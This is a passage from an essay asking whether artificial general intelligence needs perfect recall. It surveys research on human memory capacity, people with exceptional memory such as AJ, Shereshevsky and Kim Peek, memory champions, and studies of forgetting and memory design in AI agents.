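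The model also makes some human mistakes. After the generative network had learned handwritten digits, the versions it recalled were more alike than the originals, so that its 7s, for example, varied less than the 7s it had learned from. Given the word lists, the model often added the missing word, and did so more often for longer lists, as people do. But the 2024 simulations never delete anything and don't limit how much the hippocampal network can hold. They show how a memory of this design blurs details, but not that it loses whole episodes, which remains an assumption.

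The 2026 model simulates more of that loss. It uses a language model as the neocortex and stores each of 500 short stories as a gist, compressed into the space of a single token, plus the phrases that the language model predicted least well. In a story about a girl's trip to an aquarium, the least predictable detail was that she took a nap on the way. The rebuilt story kept the nap but added that her favourite part was the shark tank, which was not in the original. Spens and Burgess then trained the language model on its own rebuilt stories, which they describe as making an "approximation of an approximation".

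When they went on to train it on new stories, the old ones faded. One original told of Jane, who overslept on the first day of a new job and arrived an hour late. At a late stage of forgetting, the model still began with Jane's new job but continued with her saving up to buy a house. The opening survived because it was the cue, and the model filled in the rest with something plausible. (For this test, Spens and Burgess stored only the gist of each story and assumed that the hippocampal record had already faded.)

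These simulations show that a memory can combine deduplication with selection and make errors like ours. They don't show that brains use this method, but a comparison with human recollections is encouraging. Spens and Burgess also analysed 2,779 written accounts of events in people's own lives, and 1,319 accounts that some of the writers gave of the same events months later. The later accounts were less concrete, detailed and specific, and the model's stories changed in the same direction.

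### How much a brain holds

If people keep only outlines and a few differences, they should remember far less than they experience. Thomas Landauer, a researcher at the telephone laboratory Bell Communications Research, estimated how much people remember in 1986. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains that he treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and compared the information that went in with what came out.

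Landauer used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and short passages of music. Minutes or days later they took tests, often true-or-false or multiple-choice so that even a vague memory would count. Where possible, he compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, to exclude answers that an intelligent person could guess. He converted the difference into bits and divided by the time spent studying. The result was about 2 bits a second for every kind of material.

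The essay *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* reproduces Landauer's figures for how much people remember. People who read 180 words a minute retained about 0.4 bits per word, or 1.2 bits a second. By the essay's rough estimate, an English word in context carries perhaps 8 bits, so these readers kept about a twentieth of the information they read. People retained 2.3 bits a second from pictures.

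A lifetime total also has to allow for forgetting. Landauer's central values were a gain of *r* = 2 bits a second and a loss, each second, of one billionth of whatever a person already holds (*λ* = 10⁻⁹). If both rates stay constant, the amount held after *t* seconds is

$$M(t) = \frac{r}{\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right)$$

This total can never exceed *r*/*λ*, or 2 billion bits, because someone who held that much would forget 2 bits every second, as many as they gained. Over 70 years, or about 1.5 billion waking seconds, the formula gives roughly 1.5 billion bits. Landauer's own figure for the net gain over 70 years was 1.4 billion bits, or about 175 megabytes.

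Other measurements of what people can do also give small numbers. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist copying a manuscript, for example, makes 10 keystrokes a second, and each letter of English is so predictable that it carries only about one bit. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* cites Piotr Wozniak's estimate, based on records from people who learn with flashcards, that someone who reviewed cards for ten minutes a day over 80 years could permanently retain at most 240,000 of them. At a generous kilobyte per card, that is 240 megabytes.

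Estimates based on the brain's parts are far larger. AI Impacts (2015), a research group, reports a common view among computational neuroscientists that the brain stores 10 to 100 terabytes. The upper figure assumes 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, or synapses, and one byte per synapse. At one byte each, AI Impacts' own count of synapses would give 180 to 320 terabytes. In 2010 the psychologist Paul Reber suggested 2.5 petabytes, reasoning that each neuron helps to store many memories at once. The largest figure, from John von Neumann, counts every nerve impulse in a lifetime.

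| Basis of the estimate | Bits |
|---|---|
| Every nerve impulse in a lifetime (von Neumann) | 10²⁰ |
| Neurons that share in many memories, 2.5 petabytes (Reber) | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| About one byte per synapse, 10 to 100 terabytes | 8 × 10¹³ to 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| What people retain in tests (Landauer) | about 10⁹ |

The synapse-based figures are between 80,000 and 20 million times Landauer's, mainly because they count the most that the brain's hardware might hold if every synapse stored separate information, whereas Landauer measured what people had learned and could show in a test. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* suggests several reasons to doubt that every synapse does store separate information. Each small patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn separately how to detect edges, so the brain stores the same information many thousands of times. Synapses also carry out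 calculations, and a fact that is used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses.

Byrnes later added that learning needs spare room, because a brain may have to keep track of many unlikely hypotheses in case one of them turns out to be true. Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, pointed out that fast, energy-efficient circuits are not the most compact way to store information. For these reasons, a brain could have far more synapses than learned facts.

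Landauer's figure is probably too low. As Merkle notes, it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, and it may be wrong by a factor of ten even for what it covers. Byrnes's revised ceiling of 100 gigabytes is about 800 times higher, partly because it allows for savants who memorise books.

The larger estimates of memory capacity weaken one version of the opposing argument, that people forget because they run out of space. A memory of 2.5 petabytes could hold a one-megabyte photograph for every second of a 79-year life. If brains have that much room, people must forget for some other reason, and whether forgetting is useful is a separate question. But spare capacity would not show that people store everything.

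### The reply from picture memory

The strongest evidence that people keep more than outlines comes from pictures. Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, showed five students 10,000 photographs over five days, for five seconds each. They then saw 160 pairs, each containing one old picture and one new one, and had to pick the more familiar. On average they made 27.2 mistakes, so they were right 83% of the time. Some of those right answers were lucky. If people guess whenever they do not remember, they guess wrong about as often as they guess right, so Standing estimated the number of pictures in memory by subtracting the mistakes twice:

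$$10{,}000 \times \frac{160 - 2 \times 27.2}{160} = 6{,}600$$

He found no sign of an upper limit. As he showed people more pictures, they remembered a slightly smaller share but always a larger number.

This result weakens the opposing argument less than it seems to, because the test measured recognition rather than recall. In another of Standing's experiments, ten students saw 200 pictures and then had 40 minutes to describe as many as they could. They described about 52 each, although a recognition test suggested that they remembered about 175. Their descriptions averaged six words, such as "Train crossing a trestle", which is enough to identify a photograph but far too little to redraw it.

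The old and new pictures in such tests also tended to be very different from each other. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* notes that a viewer could have passed by remembering a short verbal description of each picture. If you remember a dog with a pipe in its mouth, you can tell that a picture of a crashed aeroplane is new without remembering the dog's colour. The same paper cites experiments in which people overlook large changes. In one, while an experimenter was asking a pedestrian for directions, two people carried a door between them and a different person took the experimenter's place. Many pedestrians did not notice the change.

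*Visual Long-Term Memory Has a Massive Storage Capacity for Object Details* (Brady, Konkle and colleagues, 2008) answered the objection about dissimilar pictures. Participants looked at 2,500 objects over five and a half hours, then picked which of two images they had seen. They scored 92% when the new image showed a different kind of object, 88% when it showed another example of the same kind, and 87% when it showed the same object in a different state or pose. A one-word label such as "cupboard" would not help anyone choose between an open cupboard and the same cupboard closed. The British Psychological Society quotes the researchers as saying that they had raised "only the lower bound of what is possible".

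The first step of the opposing argument therefore has to allow that people remember a good deal of visual detail as well as the gist, though still much less than a copy would contain. Someone who remembers that the cupboard was open can pass the test without remembering its handles. Researchers also disagree about whether the remembered details stay together. In *Real-World Objects Are Represented in Visual Long-Term Memory*, Kuhbandner (2020) discusses experiments that led others to conclude that people store an object's features separately and link them only weakly. If so, a person might remember an open cupboard and a red cupboard without being sure that they were the same one.

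Detailed memory on this scale also seems to require meaningful pictures that connect with what the viewer already knows, as one would expect if people store a familiar outline plus some differences. In Standing's test with 200 items, people recognised about 175 pictures but only about 49 nonsense syllables. Even the picture results represent little information. At Landauer's rate of 2.3 bits a second, someone who looks at a photograph for five seconds retains about 11.5 bits, compared with the 8 million bits in a one-megabyte image file. Those 11.5 bits are enough to single out one picture among about 3,000.

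Standing also tested a man he called R, whose memory was worse than that of several hundred other people he had examined. Two days after seeing 1,000 pictures, R remembered about 250 of them, compared with 770 for the other participants, and he reported having almost no mental imagery. Standing describes him as a gifted mathematician. One case proves little about people in general, but R could do difficult intellectual work with a memory well below average.

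## Whether any human has perfect recall

The second premise of the argument that an AGI must have perfect recall requires only one person at the opposite extreme from R, someone whose memory is complete, accurate and available on demand. Geraerts, Raymaekers and Merckelbach write in *Mechanisms underlying recovered memories* that nobody has yet found a person who remembers everything that has ever happened to them. They describe a Californian woman, known to psychologists as AJ, who comes closer than most.

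### People who remember most days of their lives

AJ, who later made her name public as Jill Price, was 34 when she wrote to memory researchers about a memory she called "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting". Elizabeth Parker, Larry Cahill and James McGaugh tested her over several years and published her case in 2006. Given a date since her early teens, she could usually say what day of the week it was and what she had been doing. Once, without warning, they asked her to write down the date of every Easter from 1980 to 2003. Although AJ is Jewish, within ten minutes she had 23 of the 24 dates right and had noted what she did on each. Two years later they asked again, also without warning, and she made no mistakes.

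AJ had kept a detailed diary from the age of ten, which let the researchers check many of her answers. But when they told her to close her eyes and say what her interviewers were wearing, she couldn't. She also did poorly on a card-sorting test in which the rule keeps changing.

Researchers first called her condition hyperthymesia and now mostly call it highly superior autobiographical memory, or HSAM. *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Talbot, Convertino and colleagues, 2024), a review of 20 studies, reports that researchers have identified almost a hundred more people with it since AJ. Many more people claim the ability than have it. In *Behavioral and neuroanatomical investigation of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (LePort, Mattfeld and colleagues, 2012), researchers quizzed 115 volunteers who believed they had it on the dates of public events. Most failed,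 and many did no better than ordinary people. Those who passed were then given ten random dates from their own lives since the age of fifteen, and for each they had to give the day of the week, a public event from within a month of it, and something they did that day. Eleven of those who passed both quizzes came to the laboratory.

| Answer required | The eleven with HSAM | 13 ordinary adults |
|---|---|---|
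| Day of the week | 97% | 15% |
| Public event within a month | 87% | 1.5% |
| Something they did that day | 71% | 8.5% |

The ordinary adults named the right weekday about one time in seven, no better than guessing. The eleven did far better on everything, but on nearly three in ten dates they earned no point for recalling a personal event. Recalling one event was enough to earn the point, so even a full score would not mean that someone remembered the whole day.

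The details they did recall were very accurate. The researchers asked about occasions such as an eighteenth birthday and the first day at university, then checked the answers against photographs, transcripts and weather records. Ten of the eleven made no errors in the details that could be checked, and the other got 32 out of 33 right. Their advantage was smaller on material unrelated to their lives. After hearing eight pairs of words, they could supply the missing word for 3.4 pairs on average, compared with 3.0 for a comparison group. They scored twice as high as that group at putting first and last names to 14 new faces, but still got fewer than 10 points out of 28.

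Studies of individuals have found similar gaps. Talbot and colleagues' review includes an elderly man, GC, who reported a memory for 15 of 18 dates, and a student, BB, whom researchers tested twice on the same dates. BB first remembered something from 50 of the dates and nothing from another 50. Three months later he could recall nothing from 7 of the dates he had remembered, but he recalled something from 15 of those he hadn't. Like the Toronto students with their word lists, BB seems to store more than he can retrieve at one time.

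People with HSAM also forget. In *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016) telephoned 27 of them and 20 ordinary adults and asked for everything they could recall about each day of the past week, then about the same dates one year and ten years earlier. A month later, the researchers called again without warning and asked about the original week. The two groups gave about the same number of details for days in the past week. The people with HSAM gave roughly 18 more details per day than the others for days a month old, and roughly 14 more for days ten years old. But they still gave about 15 fewer details per day about the original week in the second call than in the first.

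The tie at one week suggests that people with HSAM take in no more than anyone else but forget it more slowly. That inference is slightly uncertain, because participants had only two minutes for each day they recalled, and almost everyone ran out of time on the recent days. When the researchers retested five people from each group with no time limit, the groups again did equally well, but ten people are too few to settle the question.

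Rehearsal may explain the slower loss. Some participants said that when stuck in traffic or trying to fall asleep, they go over what they did on that date in earlier years. The participants as a group scored about as high for obsessive symptoms as patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and those with higher scores gave more consistent accounts when asked again a month later. The rehearsal need not be deliberate. *A case of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Cleary, 2026) describes a newly identified person whose memories very often arrive without any attempt to recall them.

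The ability is also oddly centred on the self. *Scientific Reports on Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, from the Center for the Neurobiology of Learning and Memory, summarises a 2017 study in which an experimenter asked participants about their weekend and told them stories in return, including one about seeing a gun on campus. A week and a month later, people with HSAM remembered their own side of the conversation much better than ordinary people did, but remembered the experimenter's side no better.

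### False memories in the same people

*False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals* (Patihis, Frenda and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people with HSAM, who are so accurate about their own lives, also resist several tricks that give other people false memories. The study compared 20 people with HSAM to 38 ordinary people of matching age and sex.

One false-memory experiment used lists of words related to a theme word, such as "window", that left out the theme word itself. Participants saw 20 lists of 15 words and took a recognition test a few minutes later. The HSAM group wrongly recognised 70.3% of the missing theme words, and the others wrongly recognised 70.8%. The HSAM group correctly recognised more of the words that were on the lists, 77% against 65%.

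In another test, participants watched two slideshows of crimes, including one in which a man steals a woman's wallet while pretending to help her. They later read accounts of the same events, with six false details hidden among 94 true sentences. When asked what the slides had shown, the HSAM group picked an average of 2.65 false details, compared with 1.92 for the ordinary group. The difference disappeared when the researchers counted only details that people said they remembered seeing in the slides. The HSAM group also scored higher on questionnaires about vivid fantasy and becoming absorbed in experiences, so they may have pictured the written story more clearly and then confused it with the slides.

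The researchers also falsely told participants that footage exists of United Airlines Flight 93 hitting the ground on 11 September 2001. In a questionnaire, 20% of the HSAM group and 29% of the others said they had seen it. When interviewed, 10% of the HSAM group and 18% of the others still said so after the researcher had explained exactly which footage was meant.

A sample of 20 cannot show that the two groups are equally easy to mislead, but Patihis and colleagues found no participant who was immune to all the tests, as a person with perfect accuracy would be. The results are weaker evidence of how often such people misremember their own lives, since the plane crash was a public event and the other materials came from a laboratory. Patihis and colleagues suggest that memories of one's own days stay accurate partly because people encounter little misinformation about them.

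More recent work supports this. Santangelo, Pedale and colleagues (2025), in *Altered brain activity during active forgetting in highly superior autobiographical memory*, showed single words to 12 people with HSAM and 30 others, and after each word told them to remember it or forget it. Five minutes later the two groups performed alike, together recognising 75% of the words they were supposed to remember and 64% of those they were supposed to forget. The people with HSAM, a group the press sometimes calls "the people who never forget", failed to recognise about a quarter of the words they were trying to remember.

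### Luria's mnemonist

Solomon Shereshevsky had almost the reverse of AJ's ability. *Solomon V. Shereshevsky* (Mecacci, 2013) recounts how he became famous as "S." through a 1968 book by the Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria. According to History Today's *The Death of a Mnemonist*, Shereshevsky was working for a newspaper in the 1920s when his editor asked why he never took notes. He said he remembered everything, and repeated a passage word for word to prove it. The editor sent him to be tested, and Luria studied him for some thirty years. Luria once read him the opening of Dante's *Inferno* in Italian, a language Shereshevsky didn't know. About fifteen years later, Luria asked him without notice to recite the lines, and he did so perfectly.

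Solomon Shereshevsky, the mnemonist Luria studied, memorized lists mainly by turning each word into an image and placing the images along a street he knew well. To recall the list, he imagined walking down the street again. His synaesthesia, a blending of the senses, made the images richer. One fence, for example, had a salty taste and a piercing sound. Luria's book attributes some of his rare omissions to the same method. He once missed an egg because he had pictured it against a white wall and didn't see it as he walked past, an error a tape recorder could not make.

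He had trouble remembering faces because, he complained, they were always changing. Edublox, a tutoring company, reproduces this complaint, along with a story that his wife had to explain the word "nothing" to him because he couldn't picture it. When Luria gave him a table of numbers whose rows ran 1234, 2345, 3456 and so on, he memorised it image by image without noticing the pattern. He also struggled to forget. In *A Little Essay About a Lack of Memory*, Luebbert retells how he imagined burning what he wanted to forget, but could still read it in the ashes. Yet his memory was not a record of his life, which he described as passing "as in a haze".

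Nearly all of this evidence comes from one scientist, Luria. A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* complained of missing details, inconsistencies and contradictions in his reporting, but thought them minor beside the portrait of a mind. In his autobiography, *The Making of Mind*, Luria contrasts "classical" scientists, who break events into parts in search of general laws, with "romantic" ones, who try to keep the whole living thing in view. He places his book on Shereshevsky in the romantic tradition, which makes it a poor source for the exact limits of Shereshevsky's memory. Reed Johnson, who wrote about Shereshevsky for the *New Yorker* in 2017, spoke to a relative who remembered him practising for hours before his stage performances.

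Other people can match some of Shereshevsky's feats. Luria reports that Shereshevsky needed about three minutes to learn a table of 50 digits. In the early 1980s the psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson gave the same task to a student with an ordinary memory who had practised with digits for many months, and the student learned the table faster. The Dante recitation is harder to explain by practice, and nobody can now repeat the test.

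### Kim Peek and the books

Defenders of perfect recall are most likely to name Kim Peek (1951–2009), because the reports about him concern exact wording. He was born without the bundle of fibres that normally joins the two halves of the brain, and he partly inspired the film *Rain Man*. The psychiatrists Darold Treffert and Daniel Christensen wrote in *Scientific American* in 2005 that he knew more than 9,000 books by heart and read a page in 8 to 10 seconds. He once finished a Tom Clancy novel in under an hour and a half, and four months later he could name a minor character, give the page number and quote several passages.

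The quantities are conceivable. If the books averaged 300 pages, reading them all at that speed would take about 6,750 hours, which a man who did little else could manage in a few years. At a megabyte per book, they would contain 9 gigabytes of text, about 50 times Landauer's estimate of what an ordinary person retains over a lifetime.

No published experiment seems to have properly tested Peek's recall of books. Psychologists measured his intelligence and scanned his brain, but the claims about his reading come mostly from his family, his public appearances and demonstrations like the one with the Clancy novel. Quoting several passages from a novel is remarkable, but it doesn't show that he could have quoted every passage. Popular accounts say he retained over 95% of what he read. To check that, someone would have had to choose books he had not seen, watch him read them once, ask him weeks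 later to recite pages picked at random, and count every wrong word.

### Photographic memory

Eidetic imagery, in which someone still sees a picture in front of them after it has gone, is the closest laboratory equivalent to what people call photographic memory. In 1964 Ralph and Ruth Haber tested 150 American schoolchildren for it. They showed each child a picture on an easel for 30 seconds, removed it, and asked the child to keep looking at the blank easel and say what was there. A child with an eidetic image describes it in the present tense and moves their eyes to where each detail was. The Habers found 12 such children, or 8%.

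Eidetic images usually last between half a minute and a few minutes, then fade, and the child can't bring them back. The psychologist Alan Searleman, summing up later research, says that 2 to 10% of children aged six to twelve have eidetic imagery and that it is almost absent in adults. He adds that the images contain mistakes, including details that were never in the picture.

One adult seemed to be an exception. In 1970 Charles Stromeyer and Joseph Psotka reported in *Nature* on a Harvard teacher they called Elizabeth. They showed one of her eyes a pattern of 10,000 random dots and, a day later, showed her other eye a second pattern. A figure appears only when the brain combines the two, and Elizabeth said she could see it. To do that, she must have remembered the positions of thousands of dots overnight. Stromeyer later married her, and nobody tested her again. Another researcher, John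 Merritt, looked for others like her by publishing a similar puzzle in newspapers and magazines. According to Joshua Foer in *Slate*, perhaps a million people tried it and 30 sent in the right answer. Merritt visited 15 of them, and none could do it while he watched.

### Memory champions

Competitors at memory contests perform in front of judges, so their results are much better documented. Most use Shereshevsky's trick of placing images along a familiar route, known since antiquity as the method of loci. They also use a code that turns digits or playing cards into people and objects, so a row of numbers becomes a series of odd scenes.

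In 2018 Shijir-Erdene Bat-Enkh of Mongolia memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. At the 2019 World Memory Championships Ryu Song I of North Korea memorised 4,620 random digits in an hour. Reciting pi allows years of preparation, and in 2015 Suresh Kumar Sharma of India recited 70,030 digits in 17 hours and 14 minutes. The 100,000 digits that Yampolskiy mentions match a 2006 recitation by Akira Haraguchi of Japan, which Guinness World Records has not recognised.

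These figures look less superhuman in the units that Landauer used. A random digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits, so Ryu's rate was

$$\frac{4{,}620 \times 3.32}{3{,}600} \approx 4.3 \text{ bits per second}$$

That is about twice what Landauer found that ordinary people retain from text and pictures. The champion's achievement is mostly to recall every digit correctly and in order, and champions need to remember the digits only until the recall period that follows. Sharma's digits of pi would fit in a file smaller than 30 kilobytes.

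Training accounts for most of the skill. The student who outpaced Shereshevsky could at first repeat seven digits after hearing them once, which is normal. He was a keen runner, and after about 230 hours of practice over 20 months he could repeat 79 digits, largely by coding them as running times. His limit for letters stayed at around six. In 2017 Martin Dresler and colleagues gave people with no experience of memory training 40 half-hour sessions on the method of loci, and their recall of a 72-word list rose from 26 words to 62.

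In 2003, Eleanor Maguire and colleagues compared ten expert memorisers, most of them competitors, with ordinary people. The experts were far better at remembering numbers but no better at remembering pictures of snowflakes, which are hard to turn into a story. Memory champions may also still forget everyday things, such as where they parked.

### Whether better memory means better thinking

Maguire's memorisers were no more intelligent than the people she compared them with. Results for people with HSAM were mostly similar. Talbot and colleagues found that their intelligence was generally in the normal range, with BB at the 90th percentile, and that their creative thinking was no different from other people's. On one questionnaire, however, people with HSAM reported less flexible thinking, particularly less tolerance of ambiguity. The HSAM studies also recruited volunteers who came forward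 after news reports and who may differ from other people in ways unrelated to memory.

The famous individuals make exceptional memory seem more closely tied to intellectual difficulties. Peek's measured IQ was 87, with very uneven scores, and he could not explain many common proverbs, though Treffert and Christensen thought he understood much of what he had read. Shereshevsky struggled with abstract ideas. But Peek's brain had developed abnormally, which could have caused his difficulties and his memory separately, and scientists are more likely to write books about people with an unusual mixture of gifts and deficits. There are also anecdotes about brilliant people with exceptional memories. The mathematician Herman Goldstine recalled asking John von Neumann how *A Tale of Two Cities* began, and having to stop him after ten or fifteen minutes of recitation.

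A single well-tested case can prove that something is possible, but not that two traits usually go together. Choosing Peek, Shereshevsky or von Neumann as the example could lead to opposite conclusions about how memory relates to reasoning. The group studies are small, but they provide little evidence that an exceptional memory makes people reason much better or much worse.

### The best recall on record

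There is no good evidence that any human has perfect recall, although an untested person could have it. The people with the best claim to remembering their whole lives can't remember some days and accept false details, and the people who reproduce long material exactly set out to learn it.

If the best-human standard means the best recall on record rather than perfect recall, it is still demanding. An AGI would have to give the weekday for almost any date in its past and recall something it did on about seven dates in ten, with very few errors in what it reported. It would also have to memorize 4,620 digits in an hour and the order of a pack of cards in 13 seconds, and recite 70,030 digits after long preparation. It would not have to remember everything or be immune to suggestion.

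It is less clear whether an artificial general intelligence would have to quote the supplier's e-mail from March. AJ might remember the day the e-mail came and what she thought of it, but nothing in the tests suggests that she could recite it. A memory champion could recite it if they had decided in March to learn it and had reviewed it since. Only Peek is said to have remembered the wording of ordinary text after one quick reading, so the answer depends on the case that has been tested least.

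## Whether forgetting helps intelligence or only saves storage

Even if no human has perfect recall, engineers could try to build a machine that comes close. A company can store every e-mail it receives very cheaply, so its office system doesn't need to forget to save space. Whether a machine should forget anyway depends on why people do. If forgetting only saves storage, a machine with plenty of storage doesn't need to forget. But perfect recall could be a defect if forgetting improves thinking, and a definition of AGI that required it would then require a worse mind.

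Forgetting can mean deleting a record for good, or ranking it low so that it stays in storage but is unlikely to come up without a specific cue. Only deletion is certain to rule out perfect recall, but much of the evidence that forgetting is useful concerns ranking.

### Memory and the chance of being needed

In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, Anderson and Schooler (1991) asked whether human memory keeps the information most likely to be needed next easiest to reach, as a library might keep the books readers are likely to want next by the front desk. They estimated how the chance of needing a piece of information changes with the time since its last use from three written records: two years of *New York Times* headlines, transcripts of parents talking to children, and the e-mail Anderson received between March 1985 and December 1989. They treated each appearance of a word or sender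 as a time when information about it was needed, since a reader who sees a name in a headline, for example, has to remember who that person is. For each word or sender, they looked at when it appeared over 100 days (or 100 utterances, for speech) and checked whether it appeared on the 101st.

The chance of an appearance fell steeply at first and then more and more slowly. For e-mail, the curve they fitted was

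$$\text{odds} = 0.34 \times t^{-0.83}$$

where *t* is the number of days since a person's last message, and the odds are the chance that the person writes today divided by the chance that they don't. Someone who wrote yesterday has about a 25% chance of writing today. After ten days of silence the chance is about 5%, and after 100 days it is below 1%. Curves of this kind, in which time is raised to a fixed power, are called power laws. The headlines and the parents' speech also followed power laws, with exponents of −0.73 and −0.77.

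Ebbinghaus's forgetting has the same general shape. Anderson and Schooler fitted his savings scores with the formula 47.56 × *T*^−0.126, where *T* is the delay in hours. It comes within about two percentage points of his results after a day and after 31 days. An exponential curve, which drops by the same fraction every hour, fits his results badly.

The spacing of past appearances mattered too. A word that appeared twice in quick succession and then did not appear for weeks was less likely to return than a word whose two appearances were further apart. People likewise remember material longer when they spread out their study sessions.

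Anderson and Schooler infer from the observed similarity between these curves that memory evolved to match the environment, though they accept that someone could call the match a coincidence. Their theory predicts the shape of the forgetting curve but not its steepness, so the difference between the exponents for memory and e-mail doesn't contradict it.

The theory also describes ranking rather than deletion. A person considers memories in order of how likely they are to be useful, and stops when

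$$C > pG$$

where *p* is the chance that the next memory is the one needed, *G* is the gain from finding it, and *C* is the cost of considering it. Old memories become hard to reach because searching is expensive. A machine that could search more cheaply would have a lower *C*, so by the same reasoning it should search much further down the list.

The psychologist Robert Bjork has a different explanation based on interference, the competition between memories tied to the same cue. Someone who parks in the same garage every day needs to remember today's space without yesterday's getting in the way. In a 1994 experiment by Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork, people who practised recalling some members of a category, such as "orange" for fruit, later had more trouble recalling members they had not practised, such as "banana". Robert Bjork interprets this effect as generally helpful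 to people, which the experiment itself does not show. He also distinguishes how well a memory is stored from how easy it is to retrieve, and thinks forgetting mainly affects retrieval.

### Forgetting as protection against overfitting

In 2017 Blake Richards and Paul Frankland proposed that forgetting improves decisions by preventing overfitting. A learner overfits when it matches the chance details of its past examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. A commuter who once had a quick journey in the second carriage on a wet Thursday would overfit by choosing that carriage every wet Thursday. Forgetting such details leaves the commuter with the pattern common to many journeys.

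The idea that forgetting helps intelligence began as a hypothesis, with some support from animal experiments. When researchers blocked the brain processes behind forgetting, some animals became worse at unlearning an old rule or at applying a learned fear to a similar place. Such treatments can have other effects on the brain, so it is hard to tell whether reduced forgetting caused this. Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards therefore tested the idea in a simulation in *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories* (2022).

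In one study, a simulated agent looked for a reward in four mazes, each a grid of 20 by 20 squares. For each square it visited, it stored how well each move had turned out, and it later chose its moves using the record for the nearest stored square. The researchers limited how many squares it could store, and once the memory was full, each new record replaced the one that had gone longest without an update. Over 5,000 attempts, agents in most of the mazes did best with room for 60 to 70% of the squares. When the agent could store every square, the records often favoured different moves in neighbouring squares, because each record reflected the luck of a particular visit. With less room, neighbouring squares shared a record and the agent took slightly more direct routes.

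The benefit was modest and depended on two conditions. The agent's codes for the squares had to indicate which squares were close together, because with arbitrary codes any limit on memory hurt performance. The agent also had to discard its oldest records, because random deletion removed the benefit. Even when both conditions were met, cutting the memory to 25% hurt performance in three of the four mazes.

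The simulation supports the idea that discarding old detail can help an agent generalise, meaning act well in situations it has not met before. But the agent with a full memory always followed the single closest record. If it had averaged the records for several nearby squares, it might have gained as much without deleting anything.

### Arguments that an AI should forget

In *Why AI must learn to forget*, the philosopher Ali Boyle thinks we should design AI systems that forget, because a finite system can store and process only so much. Even if infallible memory were possible, Boyle argues, it would sacrifice the benefits of forgetting. According to an LSE notice of the same title, the essay concludes that a machine that never forgot would be "both socially dangerous and cognitively inefficient".

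Tact can solve part of the social problem, since a colleague who remembers every careless remark is easy to work with if they never bring one up. But tact doesn't stop a thief or a court from reading the records, so deletion offers a protection that ranking can't. Current agents are poor at deletion: no system in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) scored above 70% for forgetting what it was told to forget. Privacy is a good reason to delete things, but it doesn't show that deletion makes a system more intelligent. The charge of cognitive inefficiency does concern intelligence, and experiments can test it.

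A more speculative argument is that forgetting may help an AI form stable values. In *Perfect Memory Might Be Anti-Alignment*, RobD (2025) imagines a system that recalls every past state equally vividly. It would recall its old doubts as strongly as the convictions that settled them, so it might hedge endlessly and never form stable values. It would also remember every slight as if it had just happened, which would make cooperation difficult. RobD is an amateur, and the moderators of the forum LessWrong rejected the post. RobD offers no experiments but predicts, among other things, that agents whose memories fade will settle on stable values faster than otherwise identical agents whose memories don't.

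The argument assumes that a perfect memory recalls everything equally. RobD anticipates the objection that such a memory could still give some records more weight than others, and replies that this would no longer be equal recall. He even suggests keeping a "cold archive" that the system consults only when needed. So the conjecture, if true, would be a reason to rank memories well rather than to delete them. The nearest human evidence, from AJ and Shereshevsky, also concerns memories that came back unwanted.

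*Selective Forgetting* (2026), which proposes a memory system for AI agents, calls it a consistent finding across several fields that good memory requires selective retention, but the research it cites supports this only weakly. Ebbinghaus showed that people forget, not that forgetting helps them, and forgetting harms neural networks when they lose old skills while learning new ones. *FSFM* (2026) makes a narrower claim, that selective forgetting is as crucial as retention "in resource-constrained environments". Part of its case is efficiency, which wouldn't matter for a machine with ample storage and computing power, but it also argues that removing outdated preferences improves the quality of a memory.

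### Keeping everything and choosing what to use

A system that keeps everything can ignore the information a forgetful system would have deleted, and still use it later if needed. This is useful because nobody knows in advance which details will be important. After a supplier moves, for example, a company may still need the old delivery address to tell an auditor where it sent a missing shipment.

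Li and Li (2026) built a system on this principle in *What Should an Agent Forget?* It keeps all its source material. When a question arrives, a language model picks out the relevant facts and marks any that a later fact has replaced. Suppose Mira used to work for Acme and now works for Beryl. The system hides Acme from the model that writes the answer when someone asks where she works now, but makes it available when someone asks where she worked before.

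They tested it with GPT-5.6 Luna on 264 questions. They also ran a version that kept outdated facts available and another that condensed the material into a general-purpose memory before receiving the question.

| Version | Long conversation (86 questions) | Updated facts (78) | Chains of changing facts (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.9% | 93.6% | 74.0% |
| Outdated facts left in play | 68.6% | 60.3% | 51.0% |
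| Memory condensed in advance | 77.9% | 82.1% | 56.0% |

Suppressing outdated facts raised accuracy by 23 to 33 percentage points, which supports Bjork's point about interference, but the system deleted nothing from its archive. Condensing the material in advance lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 points, probably because the summary sometimes left out information needed to answer the question. The test sets are small, and in the first two, the same model answered the questions and graded the answers. Using the archive also takes substantial computation, even if storing it takes little, because a model has to read through the stored history for each question.

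### Why rare cases may require memorisation

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that, under certain assumptions, a learner must memorise individual examples to be as accurate as possible on new ones. This result seems to contradict the overfitting argument.

Suppose a system learns to sort letters into two trays, "legal" and "sales", from 1,000 letters that people have sorted. Common types make up 70% of all letters, and the system learns those easily. Another 20% belong to 200 unusual types, each accounting for one letter in 1,000. The last 10% belong to 10,000 freak types, each accounting for one letter in 100,000. The system can learn where an unusual or freak type goes only from a sorted letter of that type, because letters of other types give no clue.

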